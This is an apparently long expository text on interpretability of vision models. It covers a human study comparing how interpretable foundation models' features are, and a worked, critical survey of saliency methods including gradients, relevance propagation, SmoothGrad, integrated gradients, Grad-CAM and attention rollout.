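For a feature that fires in a small area, most pixels lie below the mean, so m might be 0.8. A click with p = 0.95 then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875, and one with p = 0.6 scores 0.375.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level, but 0.5 is the score for clicking on a pixel of average value. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.35 in this example and 0.5 only if m is 0.5. The scale therefore slightly disadvantages features that fire in small areas.

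In the second task, participants briefly described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers call the quality of these descriptions semanticity. To measure it, they used CLIP to compare each description with crops of the feature's top images. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions of unrelated features scored 0.19. They also measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the results, with localizability multiplied by 100. The third column shows the same clicks scored against heat maps from another method, HSIC.

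| Model | Localizability (RISE) | Localizability (HSIC) | Fit of description to images | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

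All four foundation models scored lower than the similarly sized ViT-B on localizability and on both measures of the descriptions. Colin and colleagues conclude that the features of foundation models are less interpretable.

The size of the gap in localizability depends on the method used to make the heat maps, which are estimates of where a feature fires. ViT-B leads DINOv3 by 6.4 points with RISE but by 1.4 with HSIC, and its lead over CLIP shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.6. ViT-S drops from second place to fourth. Colin and colleagues say that the broad ordering holds, but the correlation between the two rankings is 0.71 and, with six models, not significant (p = 0.11). DINOv2 and SigLIP score well below ViT-B with either method. For DINOv3 and CLIP, the descriptions give firmer evidence than the clicks.

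Participants can't solve the new tasks by elimination, but they can still use other shortcuts. A participant who ignored the exemplars and always clicked on the main object might score well on features that fire there. The study has no group that clicked without seeing exemplars, so it can't measure the exemplars' utility as *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines it. In the task with covered squares, people without exemplars were right 60% of the time.

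Testing only last-layer features that matter for ImageNet's classes may also favour the two models trained on labels, because training a model to separate labelled classes can encourage features that match things people have names for. Earlier layers could give a different ranking. In the automated comparison of 835 networks, interpretability mostly rose with depth after the first fifth of a network but dropped again in the last tenth.

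### What goes with interpretability

None of the three scores correlated significantly with the models' performance. The correlations with accuracy on ImageNet were −0.48 for localizability, −0.60 for the fit of descriptions and −0.48 for agreement. The correlations with performance at dividing images into labelled regions ranged from −0.54 to −0.77, and those with performance at telling which patches belong to the same object were close to 0. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and performance are largely independent.

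Six models are too few to support that conclusion. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% interval around −0.48 runs from roughly −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship or a moderate benefit. The automated study found a correlation of about −0.5 across 835 networks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It measured something different, but the two results don't conflict.

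The strongest correlations were with locality, meaning how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer index of a heat map x with n pixels:

H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1).

For four pixels, the map (1, 0, 0, 0) gives H = 1, (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0, and (3, 1, 0, 0) gives (2 − 4/√10)/1, or about 0.74. The average H of a model's features correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with the fit of descriptions and 0.82 with agreement. This is probably because a small highlighted area shows people what to look at, while with a diffuse one they have to guess what its parts have in common.

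The correlation with localizability is partly built into the method, because RISE maps determine both the locality of a feature and the score of a click. Agreement between descriptions is less affected by this problem, but its correlation only just reaches significance (p = 0.048). In their comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between how concentrated a single unit's activation was and how well people predicted it. The two-photograph task doesn't require people to locate where a unit fires, which may explain the difference. Locality may also vary with some other property of the six models, which differ in their training data and objectives as well. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such factors.

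A model's features may be easier to understand if the model agrees with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one of two datasets, models that matched these judgements better scored higher on all three measures, with correlations of about 0.85. There was no such correlation for matching people's judgements of fine visual differences. Training a model to have more local features, or to group things more as people do, and then repeating the tasks would test whether either property makes features easier to understand.

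Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which models they understood. They were most confident about DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but it had the lowest localizability and agreement and the second-lowest fit of descriptions. In the comparison of nine networks, confident answers were more often correct for almost every network when the exemplars were real photographs, but for at most two networks when they were synthesised images.

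## Saliency maps from gradients and backward relevance

Exemplars mostly show what a unit responds to in general. Researchers use saliency maps to find out what determined the network's output for a particular image. The oldest way of making these maps uses backpropagation.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues started from a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image x₀ it behaves approximately like one:

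S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + g·(x − x₀), where g is the gradient ∂S/∂x at x₀.

They therefore used the gradient in place of the weights. A colour pixel has three entries in the gradient, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them. If the entries for red, green and blue are 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01, the map shows 0.05. Computing the map takes one backward pass.

A high value in a gradient map marks a pixel where a tiny change would alter the score a lot. This measures the score's sensitivity to the pixel rather than the pixel's contribution to the score. For a classifier that is a weighted sum of pixel values, the gradient equals the weights whatever the image contains, so a photograph of a dog and one of an empty street would get identical maps for the class "dog".

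The maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to start a colour-based segmentation and drew boxes around the results for ImageNet's 2013 localisation challenge. With five guesses per image, this method failed on 46.4% of images, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which had learned from labelled object positions. However, the segmentation also helped locate the objects, and a map can locate an object without showing what evidence the network used.

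The two-pixel classifier from the opening section, S = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), shows how the gradient can fail. At (0.2, 0.2) the hidden unit is active and the gradient is (1, 1). At (1, 1) the input to the ReLU is −1, so a small change in either pixel leaves its output at 0. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and the map is blank even though the score is at its maximum. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example without a ReLU. The function 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034.

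### Multiplying by the input

A simple modification multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. For a weighted sum, the product is exactly what each pixel adds to the score. With weights (3, −1) and the image (2, 1), the products are 6 and −1, which add up to the score of 5.

The multiplication also makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. A pixel with the value 0 also always gets a score of 0, so if 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

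Saturation remains a problem, since 1 × 0 is still 0 at (1, 1). Shrikumar and colleagues describe another problem, using a unit that computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.9 the output is 0 and the input gets no credit. At x = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but the input gets a credit of 10.1 and the bias gets −10.

### Dividing up the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the method on which concept relevance propagation builds. It shares out the class score layer by layer, from the output back to the pixels. The basic rule gives each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed. If unit i has activation xᵢ and feeds neuron j through the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

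Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where k runs over all the units that feed neuron j.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 receives activations of 2 and 1 through weights of 3 and −1. The contributions are 6 and −1, which total 5. The first unit gets a relevance of 6/5 × 2 = 2.4 and the second gets −1/5 × 2 = −0.4, which add up to the original 2.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they were 6 and −5.9, the total would be 0.1 and the shares would be 120 and −118. A variant called the ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. With ε = 1, the shares shrink to about 10.9 and −10.7, but they add up to only 0.18, so most of the relevance is lost. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Doubling them in the first example would give shares of 2.18 and −0.18. People usually apply different rules in different layers, and Sarpong and Commey report that such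 combinations have produced more faithful maps than any single rule.

In its simplest form, the method is equivalent to one already described. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reports that it reduces to gradient times input if every activation function consists of linear pieces, as ReLU does. Sarpong and Commey add that the network must have no biases and that every layer must use the same rule. In such a network, the total Σₖ zₖⱼ is simply the activation aⱼ of an active neuron. Dividing the basic rule by xᵢ gives

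Rᵢ/xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (Rⱼ/aⱼ),

which is how backpropagation computes gradients. The simple form therefore has the same trouble with saturation. At (1, 1) the hidden unit of the two-pixel classifier is inactive, so no relevance passes through it to the pixels.

### Changing the backward pass at ReLUs

Two other methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, compute the gradient but change the backward step at each ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to trace activations back to images, and Simonyan and colleagues showed that it differs from the gradient only at the ReLUs. In 2014, Springenberg and colleagues combined deconvolution with the ordinary gradient to create guided backpropagation. The table shows the signal each method passes back through a ReLU, given the ReLU's input in the forward pass and the signal that reaches it in the backward pass.

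| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a ReLU, the plain gradient method blocks the backward signal if the unit was inactive, deconvolution blocks it if the signal is negative, and guided backpropagation blocks it in either case. Removing negative signals makes the maps cleaner but can hide evidence. In the two-pixel classifier, the hidden unit lowers the score, so the signal that reaches its ReLU is always −1. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard this signal and return a blank map for every image, even for (0.2, 0.2), where the plain gradient works.

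Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but it often failed on images with a uniform background. It also seemed the worst at separating two objects in one photograph, such as a cat and a dog, when they made a map for each class. Sarpong and Commey add that randomizing the network's weights barely changes how the maps look, so their sharpness is not evidence that they are faithful to the network.

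### Averaging over noisy copies

Plain gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient changes erratically between images that look the same. They added imperceptible noise to a photograph and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The gradient fluctuated strongly, though the network still classified the photograph correctly. The gradient of the two-pixel classifier also changes abruptly, dropping from (1, 1) to (0, 0) between the inputs (0.5, 0.45) and (0.55, 0.5), while the score rises from 0.95 to 1.

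Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ g(x + noise), with noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

With σ = 0.2, the averages for the two images above are about 0.57 and 0.43 per pixel, so the map changes gradually. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change from averaging more than 50 copies. The method helps with saturation only when the noise is large enough to move some copies out of the flat region. At (1, 1), σ = 0.2 is too small, and each pixel gets about 0.0002.

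Sarpong and Commey explain that the average is the exact gradient of a different function, the class score averaged over the images around x, so the map describes a blurred version of the classifier. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs, but their own formula averages absolute values, whereas the original SmoothGrad formula averages signed gradients. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in half the copies and −1 in the rest, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1, so two people who report using SmoothGrad may show quite different maps.

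In 2017 Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, which tests how plausible the maps look. They acknowledged that the noise in the plain gradient maps might reflect how the network classifies images, in which case SmoothGrad would remove accurate information.

Display choices also affect what a map seems to show. A dark ball on a bright background can produce negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background can produce positive ones, so Smilkov and colleagues show absolute values for ImageNet photographs. They also cap the highest 1% of values, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map almost black.

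### Integrated gradients

The methods so far look at the score on or near the given image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start instead from a baseline x′, such as a black image, turn it steadily into the photograph, and collect the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. For the two-pixel image (1, 1) and a black baseline, the path consists of the images (α, α). The gradient for each pixel is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the hidden unit switches off, and 0 after that. The integral is 0.5, and each pixel changes by 1 from the baseline to the image, so each gets 0.5.

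The two values add up to 1, the difference between the scores of the white and the black image. This property is called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′).

It holds because, at every small step along the path, the change in the score equals the sum over the pixels of the gradient times the change in the pixel's value. Adding up the steps gives the total change in the score.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each pixel gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8. With 25 steps the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 steps to bring the total within 5% of the difference in scores, and they advise checking the total against that difference.

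DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, gets the same answer here in one backward pass by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on the baseline. From the black image to the white one, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT therefore uses a slope of 0.5 at the ReLU instead of the local slope of 0, and each pixel again gets 0.5.

The credits don't show how the pixels work together. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ as an example. At (1, 1), with a black baseline, integrated gradients again gives each pixel 0.5. But blackening either pixel would reduce the product to 0, while the two-pixel classifier would still score 1. Two networks can therefore have the same map even though they respond differently when a pixel is blackened. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

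### The baseline is part of the question

The map of (1, 1) changes if the path starts somewhere else.

| Baseline | Its score | Left pixel | Right pixel | What the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | why the image scores 1 more than a black one |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | why it scores 0.5 more than one with a grey left pixel |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | why it scores no more than one with a white left pixel |

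With the baseline (1, 0), only the right pixel changes along the path, and the score stays at its maximum, so neither pixel gets any credit. The opening section left open whether a map of (1, 1) should give each pixel half the credit or none. Both answers are correct, but for different baselines, so a claim that a pixel is important is incomplete unless it specifies the baseline.

Real photographs have no obviously neutral baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image because its score is close to zero and it contains no object. They warn that a score close to zero isn't enough. A photograph of a microscope with tiny adversarial changes might also score zero for "elephant", and the map would then partly show those changes.

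Black is a poor baseline for anything that depends on dark pixels. Suppose a class score is x₁ − x₂, which is highest when a light pixel sits beside a dark one, and the image is (1, 0.2). The dark pixel gets −0.2 with a black baseline, as if it counted against the class, and +0.8 with a white one.

The same ambiguity affects one of the 2017 paper's applications, to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave negative values inside lesions and positive ones around their edges. A negative value here means only that the score fell, on average, as those pixels became brighter. A network that detects dark spots would produce the same signs while using the inside of the lesion as evidence, so the signs don't establish Sundararajan and colleagues' conclusion that the network concentrates on the boundary.

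Sarpong and Commey consider a black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy or the average image. They report that when Sturmfels and colleagues switched from a zero baseline to the mean, the credit for most features changed sign. A blurred copy can give too little credit to the middle of a large, evenly coloured area, because blurring barely changes those pixels and pixels that match the baseline get no credit.

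Expected gradients, a later variant, averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. If the four images with only black or white pixels were equally common, each pixel of (1, 1) would get 0.125. These sum to 0.25, the difference between the image's score and the average score of 0.75. Averaging keeps the map from ignoring pixels of any one shade, but the map then combines comparisons with many different baselines.

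The path matters too, because the images along it may be unlike any in the training data, and the network's gradients for them may mean little. Blur integrated gradients uses a path that gradually sharpens a blurred photograph instead of brightening a black one. In guided integrated gradients, the path depends on the gradients found along the way.

### Axioms and the objections to them

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that experiments can't easily distinguish a bad map from a network that behaves strangely. If the score barely falls after someone removes the highlighted pixels, either could be the cause. They therefore list properties that any method should have and look for one that has them all.

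| Axiom | Requirement | A method that can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If image and baseline differ in one pixel and their scores differ, that pixel gets some credit | plain gradient |
| Dummy | A pixel that never affects the score gets none | relevance propagation, under some rules |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that give the same score to every image get the same maps | relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |
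| Linearity | The map of a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their maps | guided backpropagation |
| Completeness | The credits add up to the difference in scores | plain gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable pixels with equal values in the image and in the baseline get equal credit | guided integrated gradients |

They draw on a theorem from economics about how to divide the cost of a project among its users. Under this theorem, only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy all four of dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. They also prove that the straight path is the only single path that guarantees symmetry as well. In the two-pixel image, a path that whitens the left pixel first and then the right one gives credits of 1 and 0, which satisfies completeness but not symmetry.

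The uniqueness depends on allowing only one path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averages over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. Shapley values do this by averaging a pixel's effect over every order of adding the pixels. For the function min(x₁, x₂), the image (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each input half. The axioms allow both results, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". DeepLIFT's simpler rule also gives all the credit to the smaller input, which Shrikumar and colleagues consider misleading because both inputs matter to a minimum.

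*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives integrated gradients from other combinations of axioms. Sarpong and Commey think this strengthens the case for the method but note that every such proof first restricts which methods are eligible. None of the axioms specifies a baseline, and changing the baseline can change every number in the map.

Implementation invariance is the most debatable of the six. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two networks that always produce the same output:

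f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)).

For the input (3, 1), both networks output 1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs in both networks. The basic relevance rule, which leaves biases out of the contributions, assigns 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. The networks differ only in whether they subtract the 1 before or after the first ReLU, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue that such details shouldn't affect the credit each input gets.

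That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the input. But Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness concerns how a model arrived at its output, and two networks can compute the same output in different ways. A method that satisfies this axiom can't reveal the difference, so satisfying the axioms doesn't make a map faithful in their sense.

### Known failures and current use

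Sarpong and Commey's survey sorts attribution methods by their design choices: what counts as a feature being absent, which reference and path to use, how to perturb the image, and which rule passes credit backwards. The table applies their scheme to the methods in this section.

| Method | Choice behind the map | Map of (1, 1) | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | (0, 0) | saturation, noise |
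| Gradient times input | reference fixed at zero | (0, 0) | saturation, no credit for zero-valued pixels |
| Guided backpropagation | altered rule at ReLUs | (0, 0) | loss of negative evidence, little dependence on the weights |
| SmoothGrad | amount of noise | almost (0, 0) | saturation beyond the reach of the noise |
| Relevance propagation | a rule for each layer | (0, 0) with the ε-rule | dependence on the rules and on the network's construction |
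| DeepLIFT | reference and rule | (0.5, 0.5) from black | dependence on the reference and on the network's construction |
| Integrated gradients | baseline and path | (0.5, 0.5) from black | dependence on the baseline, unfamiliar images along the path |

Small changes to an image can also alter a map while leaving the prediction almost the same. Sarpong and Commey describe studies that deliberately created such changes. This is possible because the score of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders, as it does between (0.5, 0.45) and (0.55, 0.5). Smoothing makes the jumps smaller.

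Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods share the same reference, path and other choices. This is too strong, because a disagreement between methods that differ in these choices can also be informative. At (1, 1), for example, the plain gradient gives (0, 0) and integrated gradients from black gives (0.5, 0.5). Someone who knows what each method computes can infer from the two maps together that the score has saturated, which neither map shows alone.

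For convolutional networks, Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients and expected gradients as the usual methods for pixel-level maps, and relevance propagation and DeepLIFT as the usual methods for passing relevance backward through the network. Others have extended relevance propagation to transformers. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) also describe relevance propagation and DeepLIFT as widely adopted, but say Grad-CAM, which uses the activations of a late layer, is the most used tool for convolutional networks. They chose Grad-CAM for their experiments because pixel-level maps tend to react to edges and fine detail whether or not these are meaningful.

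## Saliency maps from internal activations and attention

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late layer instead of continuing to the pixels. It is based on a simpler method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*.

### Class activation mapping

The last convolutional layer still has a coarse version of the image's grid. If one of its channels responds to dogs' ears, its activations are high where the ears are. CAM requires a network that does only two things after this layer. It averages each channel over all positions, a step called global average pooling, and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the activation of channel k in row i and column j, wₖ the channel's weight for the class, and Z the number of positions. Then

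S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ.

The second form only changes the order of the additions, but it divides the score among the positions. M is the map.

Suppose the grid is 2 by 2 and the layer has two channels, [[1, 0], [0, 0]] with a weight of 0.6 and [[0, 0], [0, 2]] with a weight of −0.2. The map is [[0.6, 0], [0, −0.4]]. The top-left value raises the class score and the bottom-right value lowers it. The score is the average of the four values, 0.05.

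Maps of the same image can differ a lot between classes. In one photograph of a building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part. Few networks had the required structure in 2015, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers of well-known networks and retrain them. VGG, a standard convolutional network, then misclassified 33.4% of images, up from 31.2%. The older AlexNet's error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two layers brought it back down to 44.9%.

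### Grad-CAM and its variants

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights with averaged gradients:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

If the network ends in global average pooling, every gradient for channel k equals wₖ/Z, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM on a different scale, apart from the ReLU. Unlike CAM, it works without retraining on any convolutional network with a differentiable output, including networks that write captions or answer questions about images. On VGG, it located objects about as well as CAM without changing the classifier's accuracy.

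The ReLU turns the map in the example into [[0.6, 0], [0, 0]]. This removes the evidence against the class, and the values no longer average to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only positive evidence and found that maps without the ReLU located objects less well. That is a good reason to use the ReLU for finding objects, but explaining a low score requires the evidence it removes. To show that evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the gradients. The weights then become −0.6 and 0.2, and the map becomes [[0, 0], [0, 0.4]], which marks the evidence against the class.

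Averaging the gradients also loses information. For example, if a score equals one channel's top-left activation minus its bottom-right activation, the gradients are 1 and −1, so αₖ is 0 and the map is blank, even for the activations [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which give a score of 1. The variant LayerCAM multiplies each activation by the positive part of its own gradient and would mark the top left. Grad-CAM++ weights the positions differently so that the map marks several copies of an object. Score-CAM, which uses no gradients, enlarges each channel to the size of the image, masks the image with it, and uses the class score of the masked image as the channel's weight. That takes one run of the network per channel, or 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

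A Grad-CAM map doesn't show how strong the evidence for a class is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog almost invisibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial changes, which may be right, since a very high score for "airliner" could by itself have made the probability of "boxer" tiny. But people usually rescale a map before displaying it, so the map for a class with a probability near zero can look like the map for one with a probability near 1.

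### The cost in resolution

On a 224-pixel image, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid is 16 pixels wide, and each cell of a 7-by-7 grid is 32 pixels wide. Software enlarges the grid by interpolation, which produces smooth blobs whose outlines do not show the outline of the evidence. Even the cell size overstates the map's precision. In VGG-16, each activation in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field of 196 by 196 pixels, which is most of the image. A bright cell over a dog's ear shows where the activation is, but part of what caused the activation may lie well outside the cell.

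To restore the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, shows a cat's stripes and eyes instead of a blob. Like guided backpropagation, the added detail barely depends on the network's weights. They also covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the effect on the network's output with the maps. The rank correlation was low for both Grad-CAM (0.254) and Guided Grad-CAM (0.261), though higher than for guided backpropagation alone (0.168).

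### Why attention weights are not importance

The attention weights in a vision transformer seem to provide ready-made saliency maps. Each layer takes one vector per patch, plus one for the class token, and computes three shorter vectors from each: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well i's query matches j's key, and a softmax makes the weights from i add up to 1. The layer then adds the weighted sum of the values to vector i. Several parts of the layer, called heads, do this in parallel. In the last layer, the class token's weights on the patches form a heat map with one cell per patch.

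Attention weights don't account for the values they multiply. Suppose the class token gives patch A a weight of 0.7 and patch B a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 1, A's value would raise the class score by 0.1 and B's would raise it by 2. Their actual contributions are therefore 0.07 and 0.6, so B contributes far more despite receiving less attention. A value can also lower the score, which a positive weight doesn't indicate. The weights are the same for every class, and by the last layer, each patch's vector mixes information from many patches.

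### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed the mixing. Each layer adds its result to the vector it started from, through what is called a skip or residual connection. They therefore averaged each layer's attention matrix A, itself an average over heads, with the identity matrix I, and multiplied the results from the last layer L down to the first:

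rollout = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁, where Â = 0.5A + 0.5I.

Suppose patch Q attends only to patch P in the first layer, while the class token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the class token attends only to Q. Raw attention from the second layer assigns all the weight to Q. Rollout assigns 0.5 to the class token and 0.25 each to P and Q, because half of what the class token receives from Q came from P.

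They tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the change in the predicted probability. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with attention in the last layer and 0.71 with rollout. In a larger model that judges the sentiment of film reviews, they compared both measures with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout.

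Rollout still ignores the values and still gives every class the same map. It can also give different positions nearly the same map. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured how much the rows of the rollout matrix differ by taking half the summed absolute difference between the two most different rows. For the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), this is 0.1. In their transformers, which predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more similar with depth. If the same happens in a vision transformer, the class token's map will look much like the map for any patch of sky. Biccari and colleagues treat rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, not as a faithful account of the prediction.

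### Relevance propagation for transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation accounts for the values, but its basic rule has problems in two parts of a transformer. Attention multiplies a weight by a value, and the rule gives each factor full credit for the product. If the product is 6, each factor gets 6, so the total relevance doubles. Skip connections can produce sums whose terms nearly cancel, which makes the rule unstable.

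Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, rescaled the relevance at both places. If the two branches of a skip connection have relevances of 3 and −2, the rescaling changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The total stays at 1 and neither share can exceed it, but the branch that counted against the class now counts for it.

They then computed, for each attention weight, its relevance R and the gradient ∇A of the class score, and replaced rollout's matrices with

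Ā = I + (average over heads of max(0, ∇A × R)).

Multiplying these across layers gives a map that depends on the class. In photographs with two objects, the map marked a different object for each class, while rollout's map never changed. When Chefer and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first, accuracy also fell slightly faster than with rollout. The area under the accuracy curve was 17.0, compared with 20.1 for rollout, 24.0 for raw attention and 34.1 for Grad-CAM, which they had to adapt to transformers. Using only the last layer gave 18.0, so most of the improvement came from the gradients and relevance rather than from combining layers.

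Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) developed relevance rules for the whole transformer in *AttnLRP*. The method can run as gradient times input with a modified gradient, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains. At an activation function, for example, relevance passes through unchanged, which is the same as replacing the local slope with output divided by input. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, turns 2 into 1.95, so the modified gradient there is 1.95/2, or about 0.98, instead of the local slope of 1.09. *AttnLRP* needs about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass and also assigns relevance to activations inside the network. It doesn't keep the total relevance exactly constant from layer to layer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of language models' mistakes, accepts this because the method did better than the alternatives in faithfulness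 tests.

### Patches with very large vectors

Attention maps of large vision transformers often show a few bright spots in empty background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found these spots in three widely used models and traced them to patches whose vectors have a far larger norm (length) than the rest. The patches tend to resemble their surroundings, as in plain sky. According to *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), which summarises the findings, their vectors are less useful than others for reconstructing the patch but more useful for classifying the whole image. The network apparently uses these positions to store information about the whole image.

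If the class token's attention weight is 0.30 for one such patch and 0.03 for each patch of the dog, rescaling the map to a maximum of 1 leaves the dog at 0.1, almost black. The bright spot is accurate as a measure of attention weight, but it misleads viewers because they take it to mean that the sky mattered.

The 2023 paper's solution was to train the models with a few extra vectors, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch and can hold this information. This made the attention maps much cleaner. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieves a similar effect in already trained models by finding the neurons that create the large vectors and editing those neurons' activations.

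### Models that write about images

Vision-language models turn an image into a sequence of vectors and pass these to a language model, which writes an answer piece by piece. Each piece can have its own saliency map, and the image may affect a piece partly through the text written before it. Older methods work poorly on these models. When *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to one, the maps had large artefacts at the last two image patches, perhaps because each position can attend only to earlier ones.

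In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) multiplied each attention weight by the value it applies to and measured how much the product directly adds to the score of the next piece of text. This corrects the error in the example of patches A and B, and needs no backward pass. To follow the image's influence through the model's written reasoning, they multiplied the attention from reasoning to image by the attention from answer to reasoning. If the answer gives a reasoning word a weight of 0.5 and that word gives a patch 0.2, the patch gets 0.1 by this route. A patch gets nothing if only the answer attends to it.

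They compared the basic maps with others by deleting the 30% of pixels that were most salient in each map. On a scale from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the full one, the model's confidence in its own caption fell to 50 with the basic maps, 53 with AttnLRP, 58 with rollout and 73.5 with raw attention.

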